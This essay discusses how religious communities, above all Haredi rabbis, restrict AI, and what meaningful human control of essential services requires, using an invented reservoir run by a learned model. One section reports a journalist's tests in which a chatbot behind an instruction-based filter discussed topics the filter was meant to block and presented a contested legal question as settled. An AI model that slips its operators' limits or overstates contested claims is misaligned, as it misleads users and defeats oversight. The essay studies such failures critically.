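Writers on AI are interested in the Amish because the Amish make deliberate, collective decisions about technology. In *Learning from the Amish* (2023), Harvard political philosopher Mathias Risse treats them as a community intent on controlling how technology shapes its future. He argues that technology is never politically neutral and that regulating it should be about as central to ordinary politics as it is to Amish life. He draws mainly on the Marxist tradition but thinks that liberal followers of John Rawls have good reason to agree. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) introduces an essay in which internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman similarly calls for an "Amish-inspired conversation" about whether the changes AI brings are worth the drawbacks.

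Brian Boyd develops the idea furthest in *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). The novelist Neal Stephenson coined "Amistics" in *Seveneves* (2015) for the choices cultures make about which technologies to let into their lives. In the novel every culture makes such choices, often without noticing. Boyd wants people to make them deliberately, by first agreeing on what kind of life they want, then asking which uses of AI would serve it, and being prepared to refuse the rest. He objects to the usual order, in which a product arrives and people then look for an ethics to go with it.

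Boyd thinks that neither individuals nor humanity as a whole can do this well. If one family refuses to buy its child a smartphone, the child will say that everyone else has one. That argument is weaker if the parents of the child's friends refuse too. For the same reason, he distrusts companies that promise to build AI for all of humanity, and would prefer several systems, each grounded in a single tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism.

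This requires a group with a shared purpose, and Boyd admits that such groups are often missing. He doubts that even the superintendent of a public school district serves people who agree on what education is for. An Amish congregation is small, its members share a faith, and they have vowed to obey rules they help to set. It can also shun those who leave, which Ems calls devastating. She lists other drawbacks, including little formal schooling and strictly enforced gender roles, and says that nobody could bring the whole model into modern life. According to an essay from Baylor University (2024), giving up a mobile phone does not make anyone Amish, because Amish limits belong to a whole way of living in time.

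A town council, a union or a group of parents could still copy the Amish procedure without the religion. They could hold regular reviews, try a device in one place before allowing it everywhere, and require anyone proposing a change to justify it. A council might let its water engineers use a machine-learning model for forecasts for six months, then require a vote before letting it control the pumps. This would be slower than buying the whole system at once, and a council will never have as much influence over its members as a congregation does, because they can move away.

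Boyd also quotes MacIntyre, who argued that power lies with whoever determines the options others choose from. This is a serious problem for Amistics, because the Amish churches of Holmes County can vote on whether to allow email but can't decide whether their customers keep reading faxes.

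## Why have Haredi bans on AI been hard to keep?

Many Haredi rabbis have banned AI by name since 2023, but people can still reach AI chatbots on telephones that rabbis helped to design. Amish churches have had the same trouble with flip phones, which they approved long before anyone could use one to talk to ChatGPT. The Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews, follow Jewish law in every part of life and ask rabbis how to apply it. Some belong to Hasidic groups, each led by a rebbe. Others belong to "Lithuanian" communities centred on yeshivas, the academies where men study the Torah and Talmud, or to Sephardic communities with roots mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. No single rabbi speaks for all Haredim. They made up 12.6 per cent of Israel's population in 2022, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*,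 and other large communities live in New York and New Jersey.

### Filters and kosher phones

Israel's Haredi rabbis at first banned the internet outright. When people came to need it for work and errands, the rabbis allowed it on home computers with software that filters out unapproved material. American rabbis made a similar concession. In May 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a New York baseball stadium, to hear their leaders condemn the internet. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* quotes Ayala Fader, who wrote a book about technology in these communities. She says the leaders originally wanted a total ban but soon saw this was impossible and settled for filters.

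The rabbis were stricter about smartphones. A rabbinical committee and Israel's three major mobile operators created the "kosher phone", which makes calls but has no internet, messaging, video or radio. Kosher phones have their own range of numbers, so anyone they call can tell whether the caller's phone is supervised. The committee blocked phone-sex lines, but also government welfare agencies, support centres for victims of domestic and sexual violence, and groups that help people leave the community. Parents without an approved number cannot enrol their children in Haredi schools, and their children may find it hard to marry.

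The rabbis need phone operators to reserve the numbers and block the calls, and they need the state to allow this arrangement. In 2022 a communications minister whose coalition had no Haredi parties issued rules that let people keep a kosher number when they switched to an ordinary phone, so the number would no longer have shown which kind of phone its owner used. In July 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law under which anyone who switches to an ordinary phone loses the number. The Jerusalem Post reported that there were about 600,000 users and that officials had warned the law could raise prices.

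It is uncertain how many people keep to the rules. In August 2026 Yitzchak Amit, the president of Israel's High Court, said that a significant share of Haredim carry a kosher phone "for show" and a smartphone for real use. The Haredi party Shas called this arrogant. *“Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) quotes a commentator who thought the judge had mistaken a popular joke for a fact. Neither side offered a count, though The Times of Israel had reported in 2022 that some Haredim carried two phones to avoid social pressure.

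### The rulings on AI

On 27 April 2023, the rabbinical court of the Skver Hasidim, based in the village of New Square, New York, prohibited AI "in any shape and form, even by phone", according to JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence*. Cooper (2025), in *Hasidic approaches to AI*, points out that the seventeen signatories did not explicitly say why AI was so dangerous. They called it an open internet without a filter and applied their existing prohibition. A rabbi's secretary confirmed the letter to the news site Shtetl but said the matter concerned only New Square.

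That spring, both leaders of Satmar, a much larger Hasidic group with two branches, also warned their followers against AI, as did the rebbe of Bobov. Gold reports in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* that two filtering companies told customers they would block all AI-powered websites until they found an effective way to filter them. In June, 25 rabbis, including heads of yeshivas, issued the broadest ruling so far. They forbade AI chat by telephone, text or computer, "even if it is necessary for business", and said nothing could make it permissible. Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI* (2023) includes a translation of the ruling.

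In 2025, the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim adopted different AI rules for different groups. Adults may use AI briefly to find specific information they need, but not for entertainment. Teenagers may not use it at all, even with a parent in the room, so the parent has to ask the question and check the answer before passing it on. Women who have finished seminary may use it for study or work if their parents supervise. Israel National News also reports that the group's media committee warned against asking AI about Jewish law, because it may invent sources.

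On 4 January 2026 Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, gathered yeshiva heads and Hasidic leaders in Lakewood, New Jersey. According to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*, they agreed on a day of prayer and fasting, with a half-day fast for those who could not manage a full one. On that day schools and yeshivas were to set firm boundaries against AI, especially calling or texting it, and to promote phone lines that block it. People inside and outside the Haredi world mocked the meeting online. When Keene wrote about it, nobody had announced a date for the fast.

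The rabbis of Gur, a large Hasidic group in Israel, issued the most precise ruling in February 2026. They called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and forbade any dialogue with it on any device, even to earn a living. The ban covers customer-service lines that use AI. But Israel National News reports that followers may use some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, if the group's supervisory centre approves them and they do not allow open-ended conversation.

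In May 2026 Aaron Teitelbaum addressed all Satmar institutions by live broadcast. He leads one of the two branches of Satmar, now the largest Hasidic group, according to Tikvah's *In Lebanon, Did the U.S. Blink First, or Iran?* (2026). Israel National News reported that he told followers to avoid any device that can access AI, including kosher phones, and said that anyone who knows of a user must report them to the institution's administration or bear the sin.

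Satmar's demand in 2026 is at least as severe as anything from 2023, so the rabbis have not simply relaxed over time. But they have become clearer about what they are trying to stop. The Skver court saw AI as a new way to reach forbidden material, while the Gur rabbis saw conversation with it as a danger in itself.

### What the rabbis object to

The Gur letter says that many people have found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to talking with something that is not alive. NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report, *Раввины Гурского хасидизма запретили использовать искусственный интеллект*, translates the last phrase as a soulless statue, which is closer to how the Bible describes idols. One rabbi at the Lakewood meeting told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear may lose the ability to cope with friction, and that a marriage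 needs this ability.

Another objection is that AI takes the work out of study. Haredi men spend years in yeshivas because they regard toil over the Torah as holy in itself. A leader who spoke to Keene anonymously wanted a man preparing a few words of Torah for the Sabbath table to open the book, find a question and work out an answer. If a machine writes the talk, the man skips the work that matters. The leader also said that when two Jews learn together, the divine spark in each connects with the other, and that replacing one of them with a machine is "sterile".

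Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, a Sephardic authority on Jewish law, is most concerned about who decides legal questions. He told Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, that a chatbot will list every opinion on a question and leave people to pick the easiest. A rabbi gives one ruling and expects the person to follow it. Chuta accepts that the technology will become more accurate, but thinks that even an infallible AI would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything".

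Better software would resolve the Karlin-Stolin committee's complaint about invented sources, but not the other objections. Some of those would grow stronger, since a more capable model saves more toil and makes a more convincing friend. These other objections would also remain if a yeshiva owned and ran the model itself. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, finds that secular critics on the left agree with the rabbis that AI threatens the whole social fabric. Universities also worry about students who skip the work.

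Hasidic thought also offers an argument against banning AI. Cooper, a rabbi, suggests treating language models as *kelipat noga*, a term from Jewish mysticism for things like eating, working and speaking that are neither holy nor impure until people use them well or badly. This idea does not address Chuta's worry well, because it assumes that the user is still deciding.

### The telephone and the need to earn a living

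The Lakewood rabbis met partly because they had discovered that people could reach AI services through ordinary telephone numbers. The kosher phone kept the internet out because it had no browser and could not receive messages, but it still allowed calls, so people could use AI services that work by voice. Israel National News explains that the rabbinical committee in Israel can block a number, but the United States has no equivalent body, so the rabbis there asked for special phone lines. Teitelbaum said that the solution for computers, videos and smartphones had been not to bring them home, but he saw no solution for AI.

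The telephone made AI available to Haredim, but the need for it comes mainly from work. Keene calls the internet the "economic lifeblood" of Haredi communities and explains that online selling suits them because it gives men anonymity and lets women work from home. In a telephone survey of 795 Israeli Haredim, summarised by the Internet Society, about 80 per cent said they used the internet in their daily lives, and 35.5 per cent named a workplace computer as their usual means of access. Roughly four in five Haredi women of working age in Israel have jobs, compared with just over half of the men, many of whom study full time. Much of the pressure to use AI therefore falls on women. Two of Chuta's daughters, who work in graphic design and accounting, use it regularly.

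In Spiriton's investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, David, a 32-year-old in a conservative Lithuanian community, describes a rabbinical meeting. One of the main rabbis said they could no longer discuss banning the internet, only how much access to allow. The head of the yeshiva then distinguished going online to make a living from going online to shop. Arutz Sheva's *רב ליטאי* (2026) shows rabbis drawing much the same line in public that August, when they attacked AI and warned against websites people do not need for their livelihood.

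Israeli rabbis banned television from the home in the 1960s, and by 2022 fewer than half of Haredi households owned a set. A family could do without television and lose no income, but a bookkeeper who gives up the software her clients expect may lose those clients. Illich called this kind of pressure radical monopoly.

Suppose a Haredi designer spends ten hours on a job and charges €300. Competitors who use AI now finish the same job in five hours and charge €200. If she matches their price without using AI, her pay falls from €30 an hour to €20. At 15 jobs a month, she loses €1,500. The Gur ruling might prevent most of that loss by letting her generate images under supervision. It would be less help to a bookkeeper whose software answers questions in a chat window.

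### A filter that relies on the model

For the Shomrim investigation, Spiriton tested an AI model in a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a mostly Haredi city near Tel Aviv. The centre serves residents who have no computer at home. Its machines use a strict filter that once allowed only email and government websites. The company behind the filter now also allows some AI sites, and says on its website that it controls conversations there by inserting filtering instructions into the AI engine.

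An ordinary web filter can check an address against a list that people have approved, whatever the page says. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so nobody can approve its answers in advance. The filtering company instead tells the model which subjects to avoid and relies on it to comply. Enforcing the rabbis' rules then depends on a system that many rabbis forbid, and on the firm that trains it. If that firm replaces the model with a new version, the instructions may work less well, and the filtering company may not find out until a customer notices.

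The filter failed in Spiriton's tests. When Shomrim posed as a yeshiva student attracted to men, the model offered reassurance, warned that conversion therapy is harmful and advised him on finding support groups. A conversation about God moved on to theologies with no Supreme Being. When the imaginary student asked about military service, which most Haredi leaders oppose for yeshiva students, the model encouraged him to enlist and told him whom to contact. Because a journalist asked these questions, the tests show what a user behind the strictest filter could be told, but not how many users ask such questions.

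Making a filter stricter can lead people to stop using it. David said that attempts to control AI had made it inefficient for people who use it at work, and that several of his friends had dropped the stricter filters altogether. They presumably also lost protection against everything else those filters had blocked. In 2023 the two American companies avoided this problem by blocking AI websites entirely, but a full block is hard to maintain once customers need the sites to earn a living.

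### What some members gained

Malki, who is 21, left a very insular Hasidic community about a year before she spoke to Spiriton. She had grown up believing that the outside world and the organisations that help people leave were monstrous. Her parents were trying to marry her off quickly when she started using AI. She'd had internet access before, but it had not been the same. She began with everyday questions, then asked about jobs, the effects of growing up in a large family, and how to tell her parents she was leaving. "I understood a lot about myself and felt less alone," she said.

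Other people wanted things that the approved phone blocked. Women had complained about losing access to hotlines for domestic and sexual abuse, which can put a victim in direct danger. Shlomit, a 38-year-old mother of eight, told The Times of Israel in 2022 that she mostly accepted the rabbis' decisions, but that violence occurred in her community and many women kept a second phone. Spiriton also thinks that AI tools could help Haredim learn the mathematics and languages that many of their schools don't teach.

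Chuta described a man at his yeshiva who had not spoken to his wife for four months. The man believed this was because she confided in a chatbot and no longer needed him. The story is second-hand, and the wife may have had other reasons for the silence. But she and Malki both valued a listener from outside the community who was always available.

AI may not always make Haredim freer to judge for themselves, though it probably did for Malki. She had once had only one source of answers and gained others, and in time she even contacted the organisations she used to fear. Chuta had expected a machine that lists every opinion and lets people choose. In the enlistment test, however, the supposed student said he was alone and did not know who was right. The model answered that Jewish law was clear and allowed no exemption when the nation is in danger, although rabbis have argued for decades over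 whether full-time students must serve.

### Independence of judgement and material independence

The rabbis object to AI's influence on what people believe and whom they obey. They want to protect independence of judgement, meaning that a community settles questions of right and wrong through its own people and its own reasons. They do not claim material independence, which concerns where a community's essential resources and income come from. A Gur family buys electricity, food and medicine like its neighbours. If the power company used a machine-learning model to forecast demand, the family would break no rule, because nobody at home would have had a conversation with the model.

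A community can depend on others for goods and still form its own judgments. Jewish communities kept their own courts and schools for centuries while they traded with their neighbours and lived under other people's governments. This was possible partly because most goods don't come with advice. A miller who sells flour to a yeshiva has no say in what the students conclude, and an electricity company has very little.

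AI is harder to keep apart in this way because the same program can prepare an invoice and advise a user on whether to leave his wife. The Gur rabbis' distinction between output and conversation is an intelligent response, and probably the most workable one so far, because it tries to turn AI back into something like flour. The distinction depends on software companies continuing to sell tools that cannot hold a conversation, and on banks and shops continuing to have a person answer the phone, neither of which Gur controls.

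A community can get some of that cooperation through politics. In the High Court hearing in August 2026, Israel's communications minister argued that about 10,000 kosher phones did not receive the country's emergency alerts. He had extended the reach of two Haredi radio stations for people who had no other way to get the alerts. The Yeshiva World's *Knesset Advances Bill Requiring Government Provide Voice Messages* reports that the Knesset also voted 72 to 0, at first reading, for a bill that would make public bodies send recorded voice messages to people whose phones cannot receive texts. Haredi parties can win such measures because Israeli governments often need their votes, while the Lakewood rabbis have much less to bargain with.

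A community can also sustain a ban by compensating members for lost income. If the designer's community made up her €1,500 a month, she could obey the strictest ruling without becoming poorer. This is plausible because Haredi families already give up a great deal of income so that men can study. But the expense grows with every member in a trade where AI use becomes expected, and a poor community will eventually have to allow exceptions. Each exception for work gives someone a tool they can also ask about faith or marriage.

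Members' material dependence on their community helps rabbis enforce the ban. A family that needs the local school and marriage matches for its children has strong reasons to keep an approved phone, as Emerson's account of power would predict. Shlomo Fischer, a sociologist, told The Times of Israel that better digital skills would bring Haredim better jobs and make them less dependent on the community. If he is right, the skills that help families pay their bills also weaken the sanctions behind the ban. Some members who seem to agree with the ban may have complied because they lacked alternatives.

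So a community can keep its independent judgement without being materially independent, but only while outsiders sell what it needs in a form it can accept, or while its members will accept what they lose by refusing. Material independence does not protect a community's judgement. The village with its own solar panels, a local AI model and a spare computer could go years without an outside supplier, and its residents might still ask the model how to vote at every village meeting.

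## What makes human control of power, water and food meaningful?

A village that asks its own AI model how to vote still owns the computer, but it no longer makes the decision. A waterworks operator who approves every setting a model proposes could be in much the same position. Human control is meaningful only if people's reasons and decisions determine what the system does, so the authority to say no is not enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons, and the idea needs some adapting to apply to water, electricity and food.

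### From weapons to public services

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In the 2010s, the campaign group Article 36 proposed that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but nobody had worked out in detail what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to develop a theory of it.

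Scholars disagreed about how close to an attack a person had to be to control it. Some wanted a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Another argued that commanders who followed NATO's targeting procedures would keep enough control even if nobody took part at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that people can control things from a distance, but doubted that commanders understood the weapons well enough. They also pointed out that someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on controls very little, however close they are.

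Both points matter for essential services, where nobody wants a person to approve each action a pump takes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought meaningful human control should apply wherever life and physical safety are at stake, and used self-driving cars as their civilian example. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists later applications to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation.

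### A reservoir run by a learned model

An invented reservoir, Elm, illustrates what the idea would mean for water. It supplies 100,000 townspeople and 300 farms. A private company owns the dam and runs it under a licence that puts drinking water first, irrigation second and electricity third. An AI-run system from an outside firm sets how much water to release each hour. It was trained on records from ten summers, none of them very dry, and it sends extra water through the turbines when electricity prices are high. An operator in the control room can change any release or stop the system.

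The town needs 20,000 cubic metres of water a day and the farms need 180,000. Over a 150-day growing season, they need 30 million cubic metres, exactly what the reservoir holds when full. In an ordinary summer the river adds 150,000 a day, so the reservoir can release an extra 100,000 a day for the turbines and still supply the town and farms.

In a drought the river adds only 20,000 a day, or 3 million over the season. Electricity is probably expensive, since other dams are also short of water. If the system releases the extra 100,000 a day for the first 60 days, it uses 6 million when only 3 million could be spared, and the reservoir runs dry around day 133. The river then brings just enough for the town, and the farms get nothing for the last 17 days.

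### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people control their own actions. Someone with agoraphobia may see a very good reason to go out and help a neighbour and still be unable to leave the house. Fischer and Ravizza concluded that people control their actions only if their way of deciding responds to strong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people decide and act, so they require the system to respond to strong reasons too.

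Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record does not prove that it does, because the system also has to behave properly in situations that have not come up. One of their examples is a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

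Elm's system has the same defect. For ten summers its releases complied with the licence because there was enough water for everybody. In a drought it would use the farms' water to sell electricity, so it has followed the licence only by luck. But if the company cares mainly about revenue, the system tracks the company's reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human and relevant, but do not specify whose reasons count. They accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad aims.

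Tracing links an outcome to a person who can answer for it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the time of a crash but is still responsible, because the crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, an autonomous system's actions should trace back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for it. Nobody meets this condition if programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

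Elm passes this test for now. Its head of operations has studied the training records, knows they include no drought, and has agreed in writing to answer for the releases. If she retires and her successor never learns about the gap, Elm may no longer pass, even though nobody has changed the software.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and denied someone food. The case fails the tracking test because the system did not track the country's constitutional commitment to food, and it fails the tracing test because no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the denial. It would still fail both if the software had followed written rules throughout, so the tests apply to automated systems in general.

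### Four properties for engineers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found the two conditions too abstract to build from and proposed four properties that would support those conditions. They developed the properties through discussion and illustrated them with two scenarios, an automated car and a hiring program, but did not test them on a working system.

The Delft group first asks designers to define a "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive itself. The group would add the circumstances in which it should do so, given the values at stake. Elm's designers could let the model schedule releases only while there is enough water to supply the town and farms for the rest of the season. They could build that limit into the gate controls as a fixed rule that the learned model can't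 override, much as some aircraft prevent a pilot from flying outside safe limits.

People and the AI system also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. For example, a hiring program may measure something different from what the employer means by "teamwork". Elm's operator might assume the system is saving water for the harvest when it has no data on crops.

Another property of meaningful control is a balance between ability, authority and responsibility. People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. Elm's night operator has authority over every release but judges each hour's release separately. An hour's extra water for the turbines is about 4,200 cubic metres, or 0.014 per cent of a full reservoir, so no single release looks like a mistake. It would be unfair to hold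 the operator responsible for the empty reservoir. A screen showing the reservoir's expected level at the end of the season would help more than another reminder to be vigilant.

Finally, the Delft group wants explicit links between the system's actions and people's decisions. Those who make a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone investigating a bad outcome should be able to find the decisions behind it. The researchers admit that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition. Elm's log records the operator who accepted each release but not the person who decided to train the model on electricity prices, so an investigation would probably end with the operator and miss that person.

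### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not food.

Article 14 requires designers to make effective human oversight possible. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises this as meaning that the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

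These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved their start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. The original Act also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when its duties began, unless their design later changed significantly, so a system that Elm buys in 2027 might be exempt.

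The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or better performance do not qualify. Article 14 therefore probably applies if Elm's supplier markets its model as flood protection, but probably not if it markets the same model as a way to get the most value from each release. The company's licence and ordinary dam-safety law would bind the company in either case.

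The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, shows how narrow the category of "safety component" is. It includes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, but excludes software that forecasts electricity demand. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, because it has no direct link to the potential harm, although the Commission concedes that a malfunction could affect grid stability and therefore the electricity supply.

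Forecasts should arguably be excluded, since operators can usually replace them with something cruder. But the Commission describes one qualifying system, which detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges, as unnecessary for managing the bridge. It calls the system an additional safeguard, comparable to an emergency button. The Act seems to concentrate on AI that protects a service, while a population may depend more on AI that runs one. These examples are not final, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the general part of the guidance behind them, are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

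### Could people take the task back?

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegation from permanent disempowerment. Their distinction suggests a criterion of reversible delegation, under which people control a task they have handed over only if they could take it back in practice. A contract clause that lets a company take back the work does not meet this criterion if nobody at the company can still do it.

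Applying the criterion means comparing how long people need to take over with how long they have before serious harm occurs. Elm's company has kept the chart of weekly target water levels that its engineers used before they bought the model. A crew needs six hours to reach the dam and work the gates by hand.

In a drought, those six hours waste about 25,000 cubic metres of water, an eighth of what the valley uses in a day. The reservoir has 3 million cubic metres to spare, so it can lose 100,000 a day to the turbines for 30 days. The hard part is noticing the problem, and people have a month to do so.

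After a cloudburst, floodwater can reach the reservoir in three hours. The operator can change a release only through the automated system, so if it fails or the operator has to stop it, nobody can move the gates until the crew arrives, three hours too late. The company can therefore take back control during a drought, when the crew has time to get there, but not during a flood.

The criterion is too strict if taken literally. No person could react as fast as a protective relay, but engineers set its limit, test it and can replace it with another make. People should count as able to take a task back if they can move it to a different machine that they control. Elm, for example, could fit a mechanical gate that opens when the water reaches a certain height. The chart is useful only if staff know how to use it, and they may lose that skill if they never practise.

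### Who should hold the control?

Elm's operator can act fastest but has no say in whether farms take priority over electricity. The owner can replace the supplier or retrain the model, but earns money from the releases that cause the shortage. A regulator can enforce the licence against the owner, but one who checks water levels every three months would get there long after the 30 days had passed. The valley's residents would suffer the loss, and its farmers know best which crops can survive two dry weeks, but none of them can operate the gates.

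The food sovereignty movement has made the most detailed case that people should control the systems that supply them. In February 2007, more than 500 representatives from over 80 countries, including farmers, fishers, herders, indigenous peoples and consumers, met at the Forum for Food Sovereignty in the Malian village of Nyéléni. The forum's *Declaration of Nyéléni* (2007) asserts the right of peoples to "define their own food and agriculture systems". It puts the needs of those who produce, distribute and consume food ahead of the demands of markets and corporations, and calls for producers to hold the rights to use and manage land, water, seeds and livestock.

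The delegates favoured local and national markets but also wanted transparent trade, so their aim is closer to self-reliance than to self-sufficiency. They opposed technologies that weaken people's future ability to produce food. One was "terminator technology", which makes crops produce sterile seeds so that farmers have to buy new ones every year. This restriction is similar to the software locks on tractors.

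The declaration does not mention AI, but it calls for people to have a right to decide how a system works, which tracking does not require. Suppose a generous company retrained Elm's model so that it met every farmer's needs perfectly. The system would track the farmers' reasons, but they would still lack that right and would rely on the company's goodwill, as people do under domination. By the Nyéléni standard, the valley's people should set the order of priorities and be able to refuse the model altogether.

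It is much less clear what should happen when those people disagree. Farms take 90 per cent of Elm's water, but nearly everyone in the valley lives in the town. The declaration gives food producers the right to manage water and also defends consumers' right to control their food and nutrition. In a worse drought, farmers in charge of the reservoir could put their crops ahead of the town's water supply. Most of the delegates described themselves as food producers, which may explain why they worried less about this than a town council would. A fairer version would let everyone who receives the water vote on the priorities, but guarantee each person enough to drink whatever the majority wanted.

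The residents of a valley can decide what its reservoir is for, but they cannot hold a vote in the three hours before a flood. They need an operator to act on their decision and a regulator to check that the reservoir's owner keeps to it.

### Where the criteria disagree

| Criterion | Elm as it stands | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the licence | Fails in a drought | A fixed rule that reserves the farms' water |
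| Tracking the owner's wish for revenue | Passes | None needed |
| Tracing | Passes while the head of operations stays | Train a second person |
| Four design properties | Fails in part on all four | Set limits, improve the screen, log design decisions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably does not apply | Change the law, or the system's stated purpose |
| Reversible delegation | Passes in a drought, fails in a flood | A mechanical flood gate |
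| Food sovereignty | Fails | A vote on priorities for everyone supplied |

Most of these repairs would not help with the other failures. A fixed rule would save the harvest, but people in the valley would still have no say. Giving them a vote would fix that but would not open a gate. If the supplier restated its purpose as flood protection, Article 14 would probably apply. Elm might formally comply because a trained operator can already override and stop the system, but the farms could still lose their last 17 days of water.

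Some improvements to human control also conflict with each other. A model that handled floods better than any crew would respond more closely to people's reasons, but the company might then let the crew go, making it harder for people to take the task back. Running the dam by hand for one week a year would keep the crew in practice but waste some water. That seems worthwhile for an essential resource, because somebody has to supply the valley if the model fails. Tracing also matters before anything goes wrong, since it requires someone able and motivated to prevent harm, and that person can't do so unless the gates work.

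### Green's objection

All these criteria assume that people can supervise a machine if the arrangements are good enough. Green (2021) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

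Most of the research Green reviewed found that people oversee algorithms badly. They often defer to automated advice, and when they overrule it they tend to make the decision worse. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer could make people trust wrong answers more, and training reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. But staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Green also sees a basic problem with the task, because agencies adopt algorithms for predicting better than people and then ask people to check the predictions.

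More seriously, he argues that oversight rules can do harm. They reassure the public about algorithms that officials should have improved or rejected, and they shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Elm's owner could similarly win approval for its model by promising that an operator would check every release, then blame and dismiss the operator after the drought.

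Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about individuals, such as bail and child welfare, and may not fully apply to running a reservoir. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what that person would have done if released, whereas Elm's operator can watch the water level fall and has a month to react. In a flood, the operator has only hours to react and probably no experience of anything similar, so Green's pessimism seems more justified there.

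Several replies to Green accept much of what he says. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as deliberate, often shared among several people or organisations, and effective only if it reduces the occurrence and severity of harm. By this definition, an operator who approves everything is not overseeing. The standard is sensible, but defining it does not show that anyone can meet it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) looks for improvements in the user interface and the design of the overseer's job. Elm's hourly approvals are an example of a badly designed job.

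Another reply is that the supplier could be held liable. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports a proposal that the law could treat AI systems that are hard to oversee as defective products. If courts agreed, Elm's supplier could have to pay for selling a system whose mistakes no operator could be expected to catch, which would give it a reason to build a better screen.

Green would keep human involvement but require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Under his proposal, the company in Elm would have to put its control-room staff through a simulated drought and show that they notice the problem before day 30. The townspeople and farmers would see the results before the model controlled any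 water, which would give them some of the influence that the Nyéléni delegates wanted. If the supplier retrained the model every spring, one approval would not be enough, and the company would have to repeat the test after each major change.

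## Can people take over when the automation stops?

Even if the staff at Elm notice a drought in time, they must run the reservoir without the model, using a chart and hand-worked gates that some of them may never have touched. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why such a handover is likely to go badly. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, long before they used learned models, but her argument applies to every kind of automated system.

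### The hardest moments and the least practice

Designers often see the operator as the unreliable part of a plant and automate as much of the job as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and operators used to stay in practice by doing the easy parts, which the machine now does.

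An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with very few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and then overcorrects, so the output swings back and forth. An experienced operator who has spent years only watching an automatic plant may have become a beginner again. When the output swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. The automation has probably stopped because something is wrong, so they also need more skill than usual.

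Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

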